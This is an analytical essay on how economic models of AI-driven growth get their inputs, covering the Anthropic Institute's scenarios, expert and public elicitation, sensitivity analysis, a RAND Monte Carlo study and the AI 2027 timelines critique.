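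Anyone can also lower the joint probability by listing more conditions. Moll and Imas's spending condition combines at least three, for messy jobs, relational goods and scarce inputs. Splitting each of the five conditions in two and giving all ten a 70 per cent chance would reduce the joint probability from 17 to 3 per cent, although nothing about the world has changed. The same treatment would make their own baseline of 4 to 5 per cent growth look unlikely, because it requires AI to be useful enough to more than double growth, firms to adopt it widely, no long recession, and bottlenecks strong enough to prevent anything faster.

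Erdil and Besiroglu list nine arguments against explosive growth, and judging each one separately can understate their combined force. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance of preventing explosive growth, there would be a 61 per cent chance that at least one did.

The first and fifth conditions can partly replace each other, so requiring both makes double-digit growth look less likely than it is. In *GATE*, the world economy can grow by more than 20 per cent a year even though AI does no research. With strong research feedback, the economy needs less automation elsewhere to start accelerating. The spending condition is harder to avoid, because research has to remove the weak links before it can make the whole economy grow quickly.

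### A bet on 15 per cent

Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that technologists and economists may differ more in their starting beliefs than in their beliefs about AI. If one person initially gives double-digit growth a 1 per cent chance and another gives it 30 per cent, evidence that triples the odds would move them to 3 and 56 per cent respectively. They could therefore agree about the evidence and still make very different forecasts.

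Moll has bet on his view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms, which the parties agreed in August 2026. Moll staked $40,000 against $10,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill. Andrew Ho, who is also betting against fast growth, staked $100,000 against $25,000 from each of Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen.

MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per head in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 per cent above its previous peak. The peak is the highest level recorded at least a year before that quarter, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. The population count includes only humans, even if official statistics one day include AI systems.

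At odds of four to one, the bet breaks even at a probability of 20 per cent. Presumably Moll thinks the chance is lower and MacAskill thinks it is higher, but the stakes don't show by how much. Money would be worth less to most people in an economy growing by 15 per cent a year, which makes betting on fast growth less attractive. This may matter less to MacAskill, because his winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or other catastrophic risks.

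Growth in the final year of Anthropic's extreme scenario would be just fast enough for MacAskill to win the bet. But the bet covers a shorter period than Moll and Imas's essay and sets a higher growth threshold. Moll would still win the $10,000 if GDP per head grew by 10 per cent a year from now until the end of 2033, roughly doubling.

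## Where do the numbers come from when there are no data?

Official statistics will settle the bet between Moll and MacAskill, but a modeller who needs to know now how widely people will use AI in 2030 can't wait for them. Modellers measure some inputs directly and estimate others from data. They borrow the rest from other settings, elicit them from people, or assume them.

Korinek and colleagues list a source or basis for nearly every input to the Anthropic Institute's model. Only eight inputs differ between the modest, substantial and extreme scenarios, and they label all eight "scenario assumptions". The whole gap between 1.6 and 32.4 per cent of extra GDP therefore comes from numbers they chose, although they had some evidence for most of them.

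### Five kinds of input

The share of US workers in cognitive occupations, 62.4 per cent, is a measured input from the 2025 Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey. The modellers chose to count nurses as cognitive workers and nursing assistants as other workers. They also chose to use this share of jobs as cognitive workers' share of pay, although cognitive jobs pay more on average.

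The search discount is an estimated input. It treats job hunting outside a worker's own group of occupations as 17 per cent as effective as hunting within it. Between 2010 and 2019, 19 per cent of unemployed cognitive workers who found a job found it in the other group, and 11 per cent of those from the other group found one in cognitive work. The corresponding odds are 0.23 and 0.12. Differences in hiring between the groups raise one of these odds and lower the other by the same factor, so the effect cancels when the two are multiplied. The square root of the product is the search discount, 0.17.

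That estimate describes ordinary times, and only the modest scenario uses it. The values in the other two scenarios are the modeller's judgements. The substantial scenario's 0.08 is partly supported by data, since only 10 per cent of unemployed managers and professionals who find work leave cognitive occupations, which implies a discount of about 0.09. The extreme scenario's 0.04 rests only on the argument that mass switching would be harder.

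Korinek and colleagues base their elasticity of capital supply on an earlier paper by Moll and two co-authors, which gives a long-run value of 6. They use half of that because their model covers only a few years, but no study shows that half is the right fraction. They also take a figure of 3.1 from Bloom and colleagues for how quickly new ideas become harder to find, but have to convert it to 2.86 because Bloom's team measured both ideas and research effort differently.

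*The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025), the UK government's guidance for its analysts, calls such inputs surrogate data, meaning measurements of a related quantity or of the right quantity under different conditions. The substitution adds to the uncertainty in the original measurement. Acemoglu's use of a computer-vision study to represent AI in general is another example.

Elicited inputs come from asking people what they believe. None of the three scenarios uses them, but the authors also ran their model on answers from a survey of the public.

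Some of the assumed inputs have more support than others. The authors set adoption in 2030 at 20, 40 or 60 per cent, which is slower than the recent spread of chatbots, and explain that earlier technologies took much longer to catch on. They cite no evidence for the posting speed, the share of missing jobs that employers in growing occupations advertise each month, which is 10, 25 or 50 per cent in the three scenarios. Posting is fastest in the most disruptive scenario, which helps displaced workers and holds down the unemployment rate. One could just as easily argue that employers would hesitate during such an upheaval and post jobs more slowly.

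### How to discipline a judged number

A modeller can start from a current measurement. In late 2025, 18 per cent of US firms used AI, and these firms employed 32 per cent of workers. But a firm counts as a user even if AI does only a few of its tasks, so Korinek and colleagues set the adoption share for mid-2026 lower, at 10 per cent.

Given today's share, each scenario's value for 2030 implies a speed of adoption. Adoption follows an S-shaped curve in the model, so the natural measure of speed is the annual growth in the ratio of work done with AI to work done without it, counting only tasks that AI can do. This ratio has to grow by 26 per cent a year in the modest scenario, 67 per cent in the substantial one and 110 per cent in the extreme one. If the true share today were 5 per cent instead of 10, the substantial scenario would need growth of 106 per cent a year, nearly as fast as the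 extreme scenario, so an error in the starting share can matter as much as an error in the 2030 value.

Sometimes modellers have several estimates to choose from. Field trials and reports from leading firms suggest that AI makes people about 35 to 57 per cent more productive on each task, while an Anthropic estimate from conversations with Claude implies a fivefold gain. Korinek and colleagues start all three scenarios from the lower estimates. In their extreme scenario, the gain rises halfway to the Anthropic estimate by 2030, measured on a log scale.

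Modellers can take a range of values from historical cases. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds AI to DICE, a model of the climate and the economy. In its lower scenario, AI resembles earlier information technology, and growth in GDP per head settles at about 2.1 per cent a year. In its upper scenario, AI resembles an industrial revolution, and growth reaches 4.1 per cent in 2100, compared with 1.8 per cent without AI. If climate policy stays weak, the lower scenario adds 0.1°C to warming by 2100 and the upper scenario adds 0.8°C.

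A historical range is easy to defend but may be too narrow. The upper case is far below the growth rates in *GATE* or Anthropic's extreme scenario, so it rules out by assumption the outcomes that most worry or excite people. A modeller can also use only part of the range. In the United States, the ratio of new tasks for people to automated tasks was about 1 from 1947 to 1987 and about 0.5 from 1987 to 2017. Anthropic's scenarios use 0.5, 0.25 and 0, so even the mildest one is at the bottom of the historical range.

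A number chosen without data should appear with the reason for it, because the label "scenario assumption" alone gives critics no argument to assess. Korinek and colleagues explain their choice well for the speed at which wages for cognitive work adjust. Employers rarely cut the pay of people who keep their jobs, which suggests that wages would close only about a tenth of the gap to their market level each year, but pay for new hires adjusts almost at once. Korinek and colleagues choose half the gap per year because the shock from AI would be large, visible and permanent, and because pay cuts became common in 2009 and 2020. A reader who thinks AI's effects would be hard to tell from an ordinary slowdown can reject that argument and knows which number to change.

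The modeller should also fix the inputs before seeing the result, because it is tempting to keep adjusting them until growth looks sensible. Epoch AI left extra obstacles out of its default run for this reason. The modeller can guard against this temptation by writing a dated list of inputs before the first run and publishing every later change and its effect. Korinek and colleagues write that their scenarios "broadly correspond to the wide range of published predictions". If they picked the inputs with that range in mind, the match does not independently support either the model or the predictions.

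### Asking experts

Modellers can replace their own guess with the judgements of several specialists. Asking each specialist for a single number hides how unsure they are, and people who give a range tend to make it too narrow. Structured expert elicitation is a set of procedures for dealing with both problems.

The statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield method, which relies on discussion among experts. Each expert first writes down a range and a middle value in private. A facilitator then shows the group all the answers, and the experts explain why they differ. Finally, the group agrees on the probabilities that an impartial observer would assign after listening to the discussion. The experts can correct one another's mistakes, but a confident speaker can sway the rest. The method normally includes no test questions, so there is little evidence about how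 accurate the agreed answers are.

Roger Cooke's method tests the experts by asking them for 90 per cent ranges, both for the unknown quantity and for questions from their field whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. If there are 20 test questions, about 18 of the true answers should fall inside a reliable expert's ranges. Experts whose ranges are both reliable and narrow get more weight in the final answer, and those with very unreliable ranges get none.

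In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies, using some of the test questions to weight the experts and the rest to check the weights. Weighting by performance beat a simple average of the experts in 26 of the studies, on a score that combines reliability with narrowness. The gain came from narrower ranges, which were somewhat less reliable than the simple average's. The check was also not fully independent, because Cooke had invented the method.

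Either method could fill the weakest gaps in Anthropic's table. A modeller could ask labour economists how many of a million newly needed jobs employers would advertise in the first month, and use their ranges for the posting speed. Good test questions would be harder to find, because no expert has a record of predicting mass automation. The organiser could test experts by asking them to predict the share of firms using AI in the next official survey, but those who predict adoption well six months ahead may be no better than others at predicting it for 2035.

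### Asking 10,980 members of the public

Korinek and colleagues had the polling company Morning Consult survey 10,980 US adults between 11 and 23 August 2026, and converted each person's answers into five of the model's inputs.

| Question | Conversion | Median | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of eight tasks will AI do as well as a skilled professional by 2030? | Share of tasks × 95% × cognitive work's share of jobs | 0.44 | 0.20 to 0.59 |
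| For what share of the tasks AI can do will people regularly use it at work? | Midpoint of the chosen range | 0.40 | 0.22 to 0.61 |
| Will AI do each of five tasks alone or with workers? | AI alone counts as 1, mostly AI as ½, mostly workers as 0 | 0.47 | 0.25 to 0.65 |
| How long does a suitable task take with AI, compared with no AI? | Logarithm of the speed-up | 0.44 | 0.09 to 1.02 |
| How many months will a displaced worker need to find a job in a new occupation? | 0.17 × 3 ÷ months | 0.064 | 0.025 to 0.111 |

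The eight tasks range from writing routine business emails to making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. The median respondent expects AI to be able to do six of them by 2030 and to cut the time a suitable task takes by about a third. The median respondent also expects a displaced worker to spend eight months looking for work.

The authors then ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who answered all five questions. In the median run, GDP in 2030 is 8.6 per cent above the no-AI path, and the middle half of the runs range from 3 to 19 per cent. The median growth rate is 5.3 per cent a year. These figures are what the model implies if a respondent's five answers are right, and no respondent forecast them.

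Only 30 per cent of the sample produced a usable run. The survey randomly assigned some people to questions about 2027 instead of 2030, and the authors used only the answers about 2030. They also excluded every "not sure" answer. Weighting corrects for differences in age, education and income, but people willing to answer all five questions may follow AI more closely than the rest.

The paper's introduction describes the exercise as a run on the median answers, but putting the five medians into the model's equations gives a different result, extra GDP of roughly 10 per cent. The median of the runs for individual respondents is lower, partly because people with high expectations on one question often have low ones on another. For example, about 30 per cent of respondents think AI saves no time, however many tasks it can do.

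The results are close to the substantial scenario's 8.3 per cent, partly because the authors took values from that scenario for everything the survey didn't cover, which was new tasks, posting speed, wage adjustment and the supply of capital. The productivity question was also about today's AI, while the model uses the answer for 2030. Respondents who expect AI to become much faster had no way to say so.

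The conversion for AI's abilities matters even more. It gives each task the same weight, so Nobel-level science counts for as much of the country's work as routine emails. The survey also asked employed people what share of their working hours goes to tasks that AI will do about as well as they can by 2030. The median answer among cognitive workers was 27 per cent, while their answers about the eight tasks implied 71 per cent. Using 27 per cent would lower the input from 0.44 to 0.17, which is less than in the modest scenario, and would cut the extra GDP by more than half. The modellers' choice of survey question therefore determines whether the public seems to expect a large or a small change.

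Public opinion surveys show how widely expectations differ, and they can help explain whether people retrain, save more or ask for new laws. Workers also know things that modellers don't, such as how much time AI saves them after they check its output. But most respondents have no special knowledge of what AI will be able to do in 2030. The average opinion could be wrong even if surveying more people made the estimate of it more precise.

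### Keeping a log and grading the evidence

The Government Analysis Function recommends that analysts keep an assumptions log. For each assumption, the log should include a description, its effect on the result, its reliability, the date, the reason, and the names of the people who made it and signed it off. Analysts can leave something out if they explain why, but someone else must always review their work.

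Pedigree scores are one way to fill in the reliability column. The philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz introduced them in 1990 as part of a system for describing uncertain numbers. An assessor grades each input from 0 to 4 on several criteria, usually including fit and evidence. Fit is 4 if someone measured exactly the quantity the model needs and 0 if the link is unclear. Evidence is 4 for a large set of direct measurements, 2 for figures derived from another model, 1 for an educated guess and 0 for speculation.

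The log below gives one input of each kind from the Anthropic model. The scores are also judgements, and another assessor could reasonably change most of them by a point.

| Input | Reason | Effect of a plausible change | Fit | Evidence | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive share of jobs, 62.4% (measured) | Official household survey | Little effect on GDP; changes the number of exposed workers | 3 | 4 | Every year |
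| Search discount, 0.17 (estimated) | Job switching from 2010 to 2019 | Changes unemployment; size to be tested | 2 | 3 | When data on workers displaced by AI appear |
| Elasticity of capital supply, 3 (borrowed) | Half a published long-run value; companies can build computing capacity quickly | Extra GDP of 6.4% at an elasticity of 1 and 9.1% at 6, instead of 8.3% | 2 | 2 | When new investment figures appear |
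| Work that AI can affect, 0.44 (elicited) | Public's answers about eight tasks | Falls to 0.17 if based on workers' own hours; extra GDP more than halves | 1 | 1 | At the next survey |
| Posting speed, 25% a month (assumed) | None given | Changes unemployment; size to be tested | 0 | 0 | After asking labour economists |

Every row would have the same date, September 2026, and the same author entry, Korinek and colleagues. The sign-off column would be empty, because Anthropic did not ask the economists who commented on the draft to endorse its conclusions. The log also makes it easy to see where more work is needed, such as an input with no reason given and an untested effect, which a reader could easily miss in a long table of symbols.

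A number with a high pedigree score may still fit the future poorly. The search discount rests on years of good survey data, but nobody in those data lost a job because AI had automated a large part of an occupation. Fit and evidence need separate scores because an average would hide the difference between strong data on the wrong quantity and weak data on the right one.

### Do arbitrary numbers gain false authority from a model?

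Robert Pindyck (2015), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, argues that careful use can't make a model reliable when nobody knows its main inputs. He criticizes the integrated assessment models that economists use to estimate the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide. William Nordhaus put that harm at $11, while Nicholas Stern's results imply more than $200, mainly because Stern gives future harm more weight. Economists disagree about the right weight, so a modeller can get almost any answer by choosing it, and the model then makes a personal opinion look like a scientific finding.

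Pindyck's objection applies to the equations as well as the numbers in them. Suppose a modeller believes 3°C of warming would cost 3 per cent of GDP. If damage rises with the square of temperature, 6°C would cost 11 per cent. If it rises with the cube, 6°C would cost 20 per cent. Both curves fit the starting belief, and no data exist to choose between them. *GATE* has the same problem with the straight line it assumes between computing power and automated tasks, because nobody has observed an economy in which AI does most of the work.

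Some modellers respond with Monte Carlo simulation, running the model thousands of times with the uncertain inputs drawn at random from a range. Pindyck thinks this achieves nothing when the ranges are arbitrary too. Ye and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations, varying three inputs for AI's emissions and its help in adapting to climate change. For each input, they found the lowest and highest published values, then assumed a bell-shaped distribution centred on their own baseline. The width of the resulting range of results depends on that shape. The range also leaves out uncertainty about AI's effect on growth, which affects emissions much more than the uncertainties it includes.

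Pindyck says economists including Gilbert Metcalf, James Stock and John Weyant might find his verdict too harsh, and he sets out the main replies to it. One is that all models simplify, and a flawed one may be better than none. Another is that experts who give an opinion must also have some model in their heads, so it seems better to write it down. Pindyck agrees that models help people reason consistently and are useful for teaching, but he objects to using them for forecasts and for setting policy.

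Scenario models often make only limited claims for their numbers. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios and recommend no policy. Epoch AI calls *GATE*'s results conditional forecasts and warns that the exact figures are much less reliable than the general patterns. But readers still treat the figures as forecasts, as Cunningham's list shows, and a warning in the documentation does little to prevent this once a figure is quoted elsewhere.

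The argument for writing the model down is stronger when the model is simple enough to check. Anthropic's model has 44 equations for every month, but multiplying three inputs by the labour share comes close to its productivity gains, so a critic can see where the gains come from. Pindyck's complaint about black boxes applies more to *GATE*, where a reader has to trust a computer search over 800 choices.

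His own proposal is to ask a range of experts about the worst outcomes and put their answers into a very simple calculation. In his example, there is a 20 per cent chance that climate change cuts GDP by 10 per cent, a 10 per cent chance of a 30 per cent cut and a 5 per cent chance of a 50 per cent cut. The average loss is 7.5 per cent of GDP. The calculation is easy to follow, but a reader who doubts the 5 per cent chance has no reasoning to examine. The forecasts of AI-driven growth that Karger and colleagues collected from economists have the same weakness. Asking experts for a model's inputs instead of its final answer would show more of the reasoning. The Anthropic survey asked for inputs, but from members of the public instead of experts.

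## Which judgements decide the result?

An assumptions log shows which inputs have weak support, but weak support only matters if changing the input changes the result. Sensitivity analysis tests this by rerunning the model with different assumptions. The simplest version changes one input at a time, while more thorough versions change many inputs together or replace the equations.

### One input at a time

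The three-input formula for Anthropic's model, 0.6 × *m* × *d* × *a*, gives a productivity gain of 3.2 per cent by 2030 in the substantial scenario. The table shows the gain when one input takes its value from the modest or extreme scenario and the other two keep their substantial values.

| Input changed | Range | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|
| Affected mass, *m* | 0.2 to 0.5 | 2.2% to 5.4% |
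| Adoption share, *d* | 0.2 to 0.6 | 1.6% to 4.9% |
| Log gain per task, *a* | 0.30 to 0.80 | 2.2% to 5.8% |

The three inputs matter about equally. Adoption has the largest effect when measured as a ratio, and the gain per task has the largest when measured in percentage points. The ranking also depends on the range assumed for each input. If a modeller were sure that adoption would be between 35 and 45 per cent, adoption would hardly affect the result.

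Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity of capital supply at 3 by judgement, and tested that choice by also trying 1, 6 and infinity. At infinity, the economy can get any amount of capital without paying a higher return, like a small country borrowing on world markets.

| Elasticity of capital supply | 1 | 3 | 6 | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Substantial scenario, relative to the no-AI path* | | | | |
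| GDP | +6.4% | +8.3% | +9.1% | +10.0% |
| Average wage | −1.6% | +2.1% | +3.7% | +5.6% |
| *Extreme scenario, relative to the no-AI path* | | | | |
| GDP | +21.3% | +32.4% | +37.2% | +43.3% |
| Average wage | −9.2% | +9.7% | +18.3% | +30.1% |

This elasticity affects GDP much less than the assumptions about AI do. Changing it moves GDP in the substantial scenario by less than 4 percentage points, while the modest and extreme scenarios are 31 points apart. But it determines whether the average worker gains or loses. In the extreme scenario with an elasticity of 1, the net return on capital rises from 6.5 to 10.3 per cent a year, and wages end up below both today's level and the level they would have reached without AI.

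### Break-even values

A break-even value is the value of an input at which the conclusion changes. It is useful when nobody knows the input precisely, because the reader only has to decide whether the true value is more likely to be above or below it.

In the runs above, the average wage breaks even at an elasticity between 1 and 3. Korinek and colleagues give an approximate formula, which puts the break-even at 1.3 in the substantial scenario and just under 1 in the extreme one. The figure for the extreme scenario can't be right, because wages fall by 9 per cent in their own run with an elasticity of 1. The approximation is inaccurate when AI's effects are that large. Solving their exact equations, with everyone employed and no extra research, gives about 1.7 in the substantial scenario and 2.1 in the extreme one.

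Those values are uncomfortably close to 3, given that the authors think ordinary saving over five years would imply a lower figure. The GDP results would hold with an elasticity of 1.5, but the claim that average wages rise would not.

### Pay or unemployment

The authors also varied how quickly wages in cognitive occupations move towards their market level. The column headed "Half" is their baseline.

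| Extreme scenario in 2030: share of the wage gap closed each year | All | Half | A quarter | A tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive wage, relative to the no-AI path | −42.2% | −11.5% | −2.9% | +2.8% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.6% | 17.9% | 21.7% | 24.0% |
| Average wage, relative to the no-AI path | +1.6% | +9.7% | +11.1% | +11.9% |
| GDP, relative to the no-AI path | +36.6% | +32.4% | +30.5% | +29.2% |

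If wages are fully flexible, almost everyone stays employed, but cognitive workers' pay falls by more than 40%. If wages adjust very slowly, nearly a quarter of cognitive workers are unemployed, and those who keep their jobs earn slightly more than they would have without AI.

The average wage is highest when the most people are out of work, because it includes only those with jobs. Total pay in cognitive occupations is a better measure of the loss. It falls by about 43 per cent with flexible wages and by 26 per cent with the slowest adjustment, so slow adjustment reduces the total loss but concentrates it on fewer people. The speed of wage adjustment hardly affects GDP, so looking only at GDP would miss these differences.

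### Several inputs at once

Changing one input at a time does not show the effect of changing several together. None of the single changes to *m*, *d* or *a* raises the productivity gain above 5.8 per cent, but setting all three to their highest values raises it to 14.4 per cent.

A combination of assumptions can also change who benefits from AI without changing GDP much. In one run, Korinek and colleagues keep the substantial scenario's values for what AI can do, how widely people use it and how much it helps, but use the extreme scenario's values for automation, new tasks and job searching. They also lower the elasticity of capital supply to 1. GDP is 7.2 per cent above the no-AI path, close to the 8.3 per cent in the substantial scenario. But total labour income is about 7 per cent lower than without AI, whereas in the substantial scenario it is 1.4 per cent higher. Restoring cognitive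 workers' lost income would take 84 per cent of the gain in GDP.

That case was chosen by hand. A dozen uncertain inputs have too many combinations to check that way, but a computer can run the model thousands of times and search the results. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, developed a method for this called scenario discovery. The analyst names an outcome, and an algorithm looks for simple limits on a few inputs that separate the runs with that outcome from the rest. A good set of limits captures most of the runs with that outcome and few others.

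The three-input formula can be searched by hand, because three values for each input make only 27 combinations. Eight of them give a productivity gain above 5 per cent, the outcome of interest here. None of the eight has adoption at 20 per cent, because the highest values of the other two inputs then give only 4.8 per cent. All eight have adoption of at least 40 per cent and an affected mass of 0.5, a gain per task of 0.80, or both. Ten combinations meet that description, including two that do not exceed 5 per cent.

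The search reduces a long list of runs to a claim that people can debate. Anyone who accepts the model and expects a gain above 5 per cent by 2030 must also expect both much wider adoption than the modest scenario assumes and AI that either reaches half of all tasks or more than doubles productivity on the tasks it does. The search needs no probabilities, but its result depends on the values the modeller chose to try.

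### When inputs move together

Assigning probabilities to the inputs requires another judgement, about whether they tend to be high or low together. The highest value of *m* × *d* × *a* is 20 times the lowest. Suppose a modeller treats each input's lowest and highest values as its 10th and 90th percentiles, so that it has a one in ten chance of falling below that range and the same chance of falling above it. Suppose also that each input is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve.

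If the inputs are independent, a high value of one usually meets a middling or low value of another, and the extremes partly cancel. The logarithms of the three ranges then combine like the sides of a right-angled box:

log of the product's range = √((ln 2.5)² + (ln 3)² + (ln 2.67)²) = 1.73.

The product's 90th percentile is then e^1.73, or 5.7, times its 10th. If the inputs always move together, the ranges of their logarithms add up, and the ratio is the full factor of 20.

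| Correlation between each pair of inputs (in logs) | Productivity gain, 10th to 90th percentile | Ratio | Chance of at least 14.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4% to 7.7% | 5.7 | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.9% to 11% | 12 | 6% |
| 1 | 0.7% to 14.4% | 20 | 10% |

Every row has a median of 3.2 per cent and the same range for each input, but the chance of a productivity gain as large as the extreme scenario's rises from about one in 75 to one in ten.

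It isn't obvious which row is right. More capable AI would affect more tasks, save more on each of them, and give people more reason to use it, so the inputs should rise together. But each newly affected task may be harder for AI than the previous ones, which would lower the average gain as the affected mass grows. In the three published scenarios, all three inputs are low in one case and high in another, as if the correlation were 1. A modeller who draws each input separately in a spreadsheet sets the correlation to 0, often without noticing.

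A modeller who publishes a range for the result therefore has to state the assumed correlation and the reason for it. If there is no good reason to prefer one value, it is better to publish two ranges, one assuming independence and the other full correlation. The shape of the distribution needs the same care, because the lognormal curve used here gives the affected mass a 3 per cent chance of exceeding all cognitive work, which is impossible in the model.

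The survey runs by Korinek and colleagues partly avoid the problem, because they use each respondent's own set of answers and so preserve any correlation between people's beliefs. But the model needs the correlation between the outcomes themselves, which is a different quantity. Optimists may give high answers to every question even if adoption and capability turn out to be unrelated.

### A thousand runs at RAND

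*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) uses Monte Carlo simulation to compare two hypothetical economies from 2025 to 2045, which start with the same GDP, capital, population and technology. In "Tool World", AI only helps people with their work, and research speeds up because each human researcher gets more done. In "Agent World", AI systems can fully replace workers and researchers, and their number grows with the stock of computing hardware. Once agents can help create more agents, falling computing prices increase their number even faster.

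The study, published by RAND, makes 1,000 draws of the uncertain inputs and runs both economies on each draw. It uses Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each input's range into equally likely slices and draws once from every slice, so that no part of the range goes untested. Sytsma also grades the evidence for each input. These are some of them:

| Input | Range | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP saved and invested | 20% to 30% | Well established |
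| Share of GDP spent on computing hardware | 0.3% to 10% | Weakly grounded |
| Agents per unit of computing | 0.00001 to 0.01 | Highly speculative |
| Output of one agent, relative to one worker | 1 to 10 | Highly speculative |
| Research output of one agent, relative to one researcher | 1 to 20 | Highly speculative |
| Earliest year agents can multiply themselves | 2026 to 2030 | Pure speculation |

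On average, the economy grows by 5.8 per cent a year with agents and 2.0 per cent with tools, a gap of 3.8 percentage points. The median gap is 2.6 points. By 2045 the economy with agents is on average about 3.6 times as large as the economy with tools, but a few runs with explosive growth raise that average. With the median growth gap, it would be only about 1.7 times as large.

To find out which inputs matter, Sytsma trained a statistical model to predict the growth gap from the inputs, then shuffled the values of one input at a time to see how much worse the predictions became. The number of agents per unit of computing mattered most, but spending on computing hardware and the research output of each agent were also important. None of the three is graded better than "weakly grounded", so the result depends mainly on the inputs with the least evidence behind them.

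The study does not specify these inputs clearly enough. Its range for agents per unit of computing spans a factor of 1,000, but it does not state how likely different values in that range are. The median is 0.005 if all values are equally likely, but 0.0003, about a sixteenth as much, if each tenfold interval is equally likely. The study also gives two upper limits for the research output of an agent, 10 in the main text and 20 in the table and appendix.

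The agent economy grew faster in 98 per cent of the draws, but the setup nearly guarantees that result. Sytsma calls it unsurprising, because the size of the human population limits growth only in the tool economy. The ranges also exclude agents less productive than an average worker, although, according to the study, present systems may fall into that group.

### What random draws can't add

A range from a Monte Carlo simulation describes the spread of the simulated results. Sytsma estimates, for example, that making self-multiplying agents possible one year sooner would be worth 60 per cent of a year's GDP in the median run, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 20 to 380 per cent. That range has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value only if the input distributions express well-founded probabilities and the equations are right.

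Pindyck's objection to arbitrary ranges applies here. Running the model more times would give a more precise average of the assumed distribution, but it would add no information about AI beyond the ranges the modeller chose. Doubling the upper limit for agents' productivity, for example, would change the average even if there were no new evidence.

Sytsma says that the scenarios are not predictions, but then uses the frequency of outcomes among the draws as their probability to calculate how a cautious planner should choose between the two worlds. The calculation needs real probabilities, which the draws can't supply. By this calculation, the safety and other benefits of staying with tools would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times current yearly GDP for the planner to choose them, depending on the planner's attitude to risk.

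Random draws are still useful for identifying which inputs to study first and finding combinations that nobody had considered. A conclusion that holds across every plausible draw deserves more confidence than one that holds only at the baseline, unless the equations guarantee it whatever the inputs.

### The equations are assumptions too

Varying only a model's inputs can't show how much its results depend on its equations. In the RAND study, AI agents are perfect substitutes for people in every run. With a thousand times today's effective workforce and the same amount of ordinary capital, its production equation makes output 89 times as large. If agents could do only half of all tasks, and the elasticity between tasks were 0.5, output could rise at most about 2.5-fold however many agents there were. No draw includes that limit. Sytsma acknowledges that growth would probably be much lower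 if people and AI complemented each other, but the ranking of inputs doesn't cover this assumption because it isn't an input.

The choice of one curve can greatly affect a forecast, as a dispute about the model published with *AI 2027* shows. *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the near future of AI, came out in April 2025. Its model forecasts when an AI system will first match the best human programmers while working faster and more cheaply. One version extends the trend in AI's time horizon, which is the length of task that AI can complete with a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. The modellers gave a 45 per cent weight to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the one before.

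In June 2025 a critic who writes under the name titotal objected that this curve had little support and strange properties. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take a total of 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite by then, whatever its initial length.

This makes the starting point much less important than it is on an ordinary exponential curve. Suppose the horizon starts at 15 minutes and has to reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, with no help from AI in its own development. This takes 58 months with a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, and 34 months with shrinking doubling times. Starting at 15 seconds instead would add 27 months on the exponential curve but only 5 months with shrinking doubling times. The 10 per cent figure matters a great deal, since changing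 it to 5 per cent lengthens the 34 months to 44. Yet the original simulation held that figure fixed, so the published range of dates didn't reflect any doubt about it.

In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the modellers agree that many curves fit the past data and that their original case for this one was underdeveloped, but they now think they should have given it more weight. One of their arguments is that an AI system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, and a horizon that only grows exponentially can't become infinite in finite time. This is a good reason to expect faster than exponential growth at some point, but it doesn't show that the speed-up has begun or that each doubling should take 10 per cent less time than the last.

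According to the reply, fixing the errors and weaknesses that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had pointed out, along with a few smaller changes, moved one modeller's median date from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of such a system by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 per cent. Nine months of the delay came from a single coding mistake in how the model calculated AI's contribution to its own development. Varying the inputs would not have exposed that mistake, because every run contained it. The reply notes that errors in other models can have equally large effects. It says that correcting some key inputs in Davidson's takeoff model, which *GATE* builds on, brings that model's median date for transformative AI forward from about 2040 to about 2030.

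Another objection was that the model fitted past data badly. The modellers blame this mostly on the same bug. With the bug fixed, the curve with shrinking doubling times matches past horizons much better, and the exponential one matches them worse. They admit they hadn't checked this before publication and were lucky with the result. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, thinks much of the dispute is about how closely such a model has to match past data, and that titotal sometimes asks for too much. Even a close match wouldn't settle which curve to use, because curves that fit past data similarly well can give forecasts that differ by years.

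The modellers defend their approach by arguing that people have to make decisions that depend on AI's progress anyway, and that intuition combined with a model is better than intuition alone. Here the model did make the judgement easier to challenge. Because the code was public, titotal could find the bug, and a reader who distrusted the disputed curve could remove it by setting its probability to roughly zero, as *The practical value of flawed models* describes. But the headline date blended two curves whose dates differ by about two years in the simple example above. Publishing a separate date for each curve would have shown readers how much depended on that choice without them having to read the code.

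## How can a scenario be checked as events unfold?

Testing scenarios requires a quantity that someone will measure, a measurement date, and the value each scenario implies for that date. The *AI 2027* story included such values from the start. Readers can calculate them for the Anthropic Institute's model from its equations.

### Expected values for adoption

Korinek and colleagues set the adoption share only for mid-2026 and the start of 2030. Between those dates, the ratio of work done with AI to work done without it grows at a constant rate. In the modest scenario, that ratio starts at 10 to 90, or 0.111, and grows by 26 per cent a year. By mid-2027 it reaches 0.140, so adoption is 12.3 per cent. Values for other dates in this period can be calculated the same way.

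| Adoption | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Mid-2027 | 12.3% | 15.6% | 18.9% |
| End of 2027 | 13.6% | 19.3% | 25.3% |
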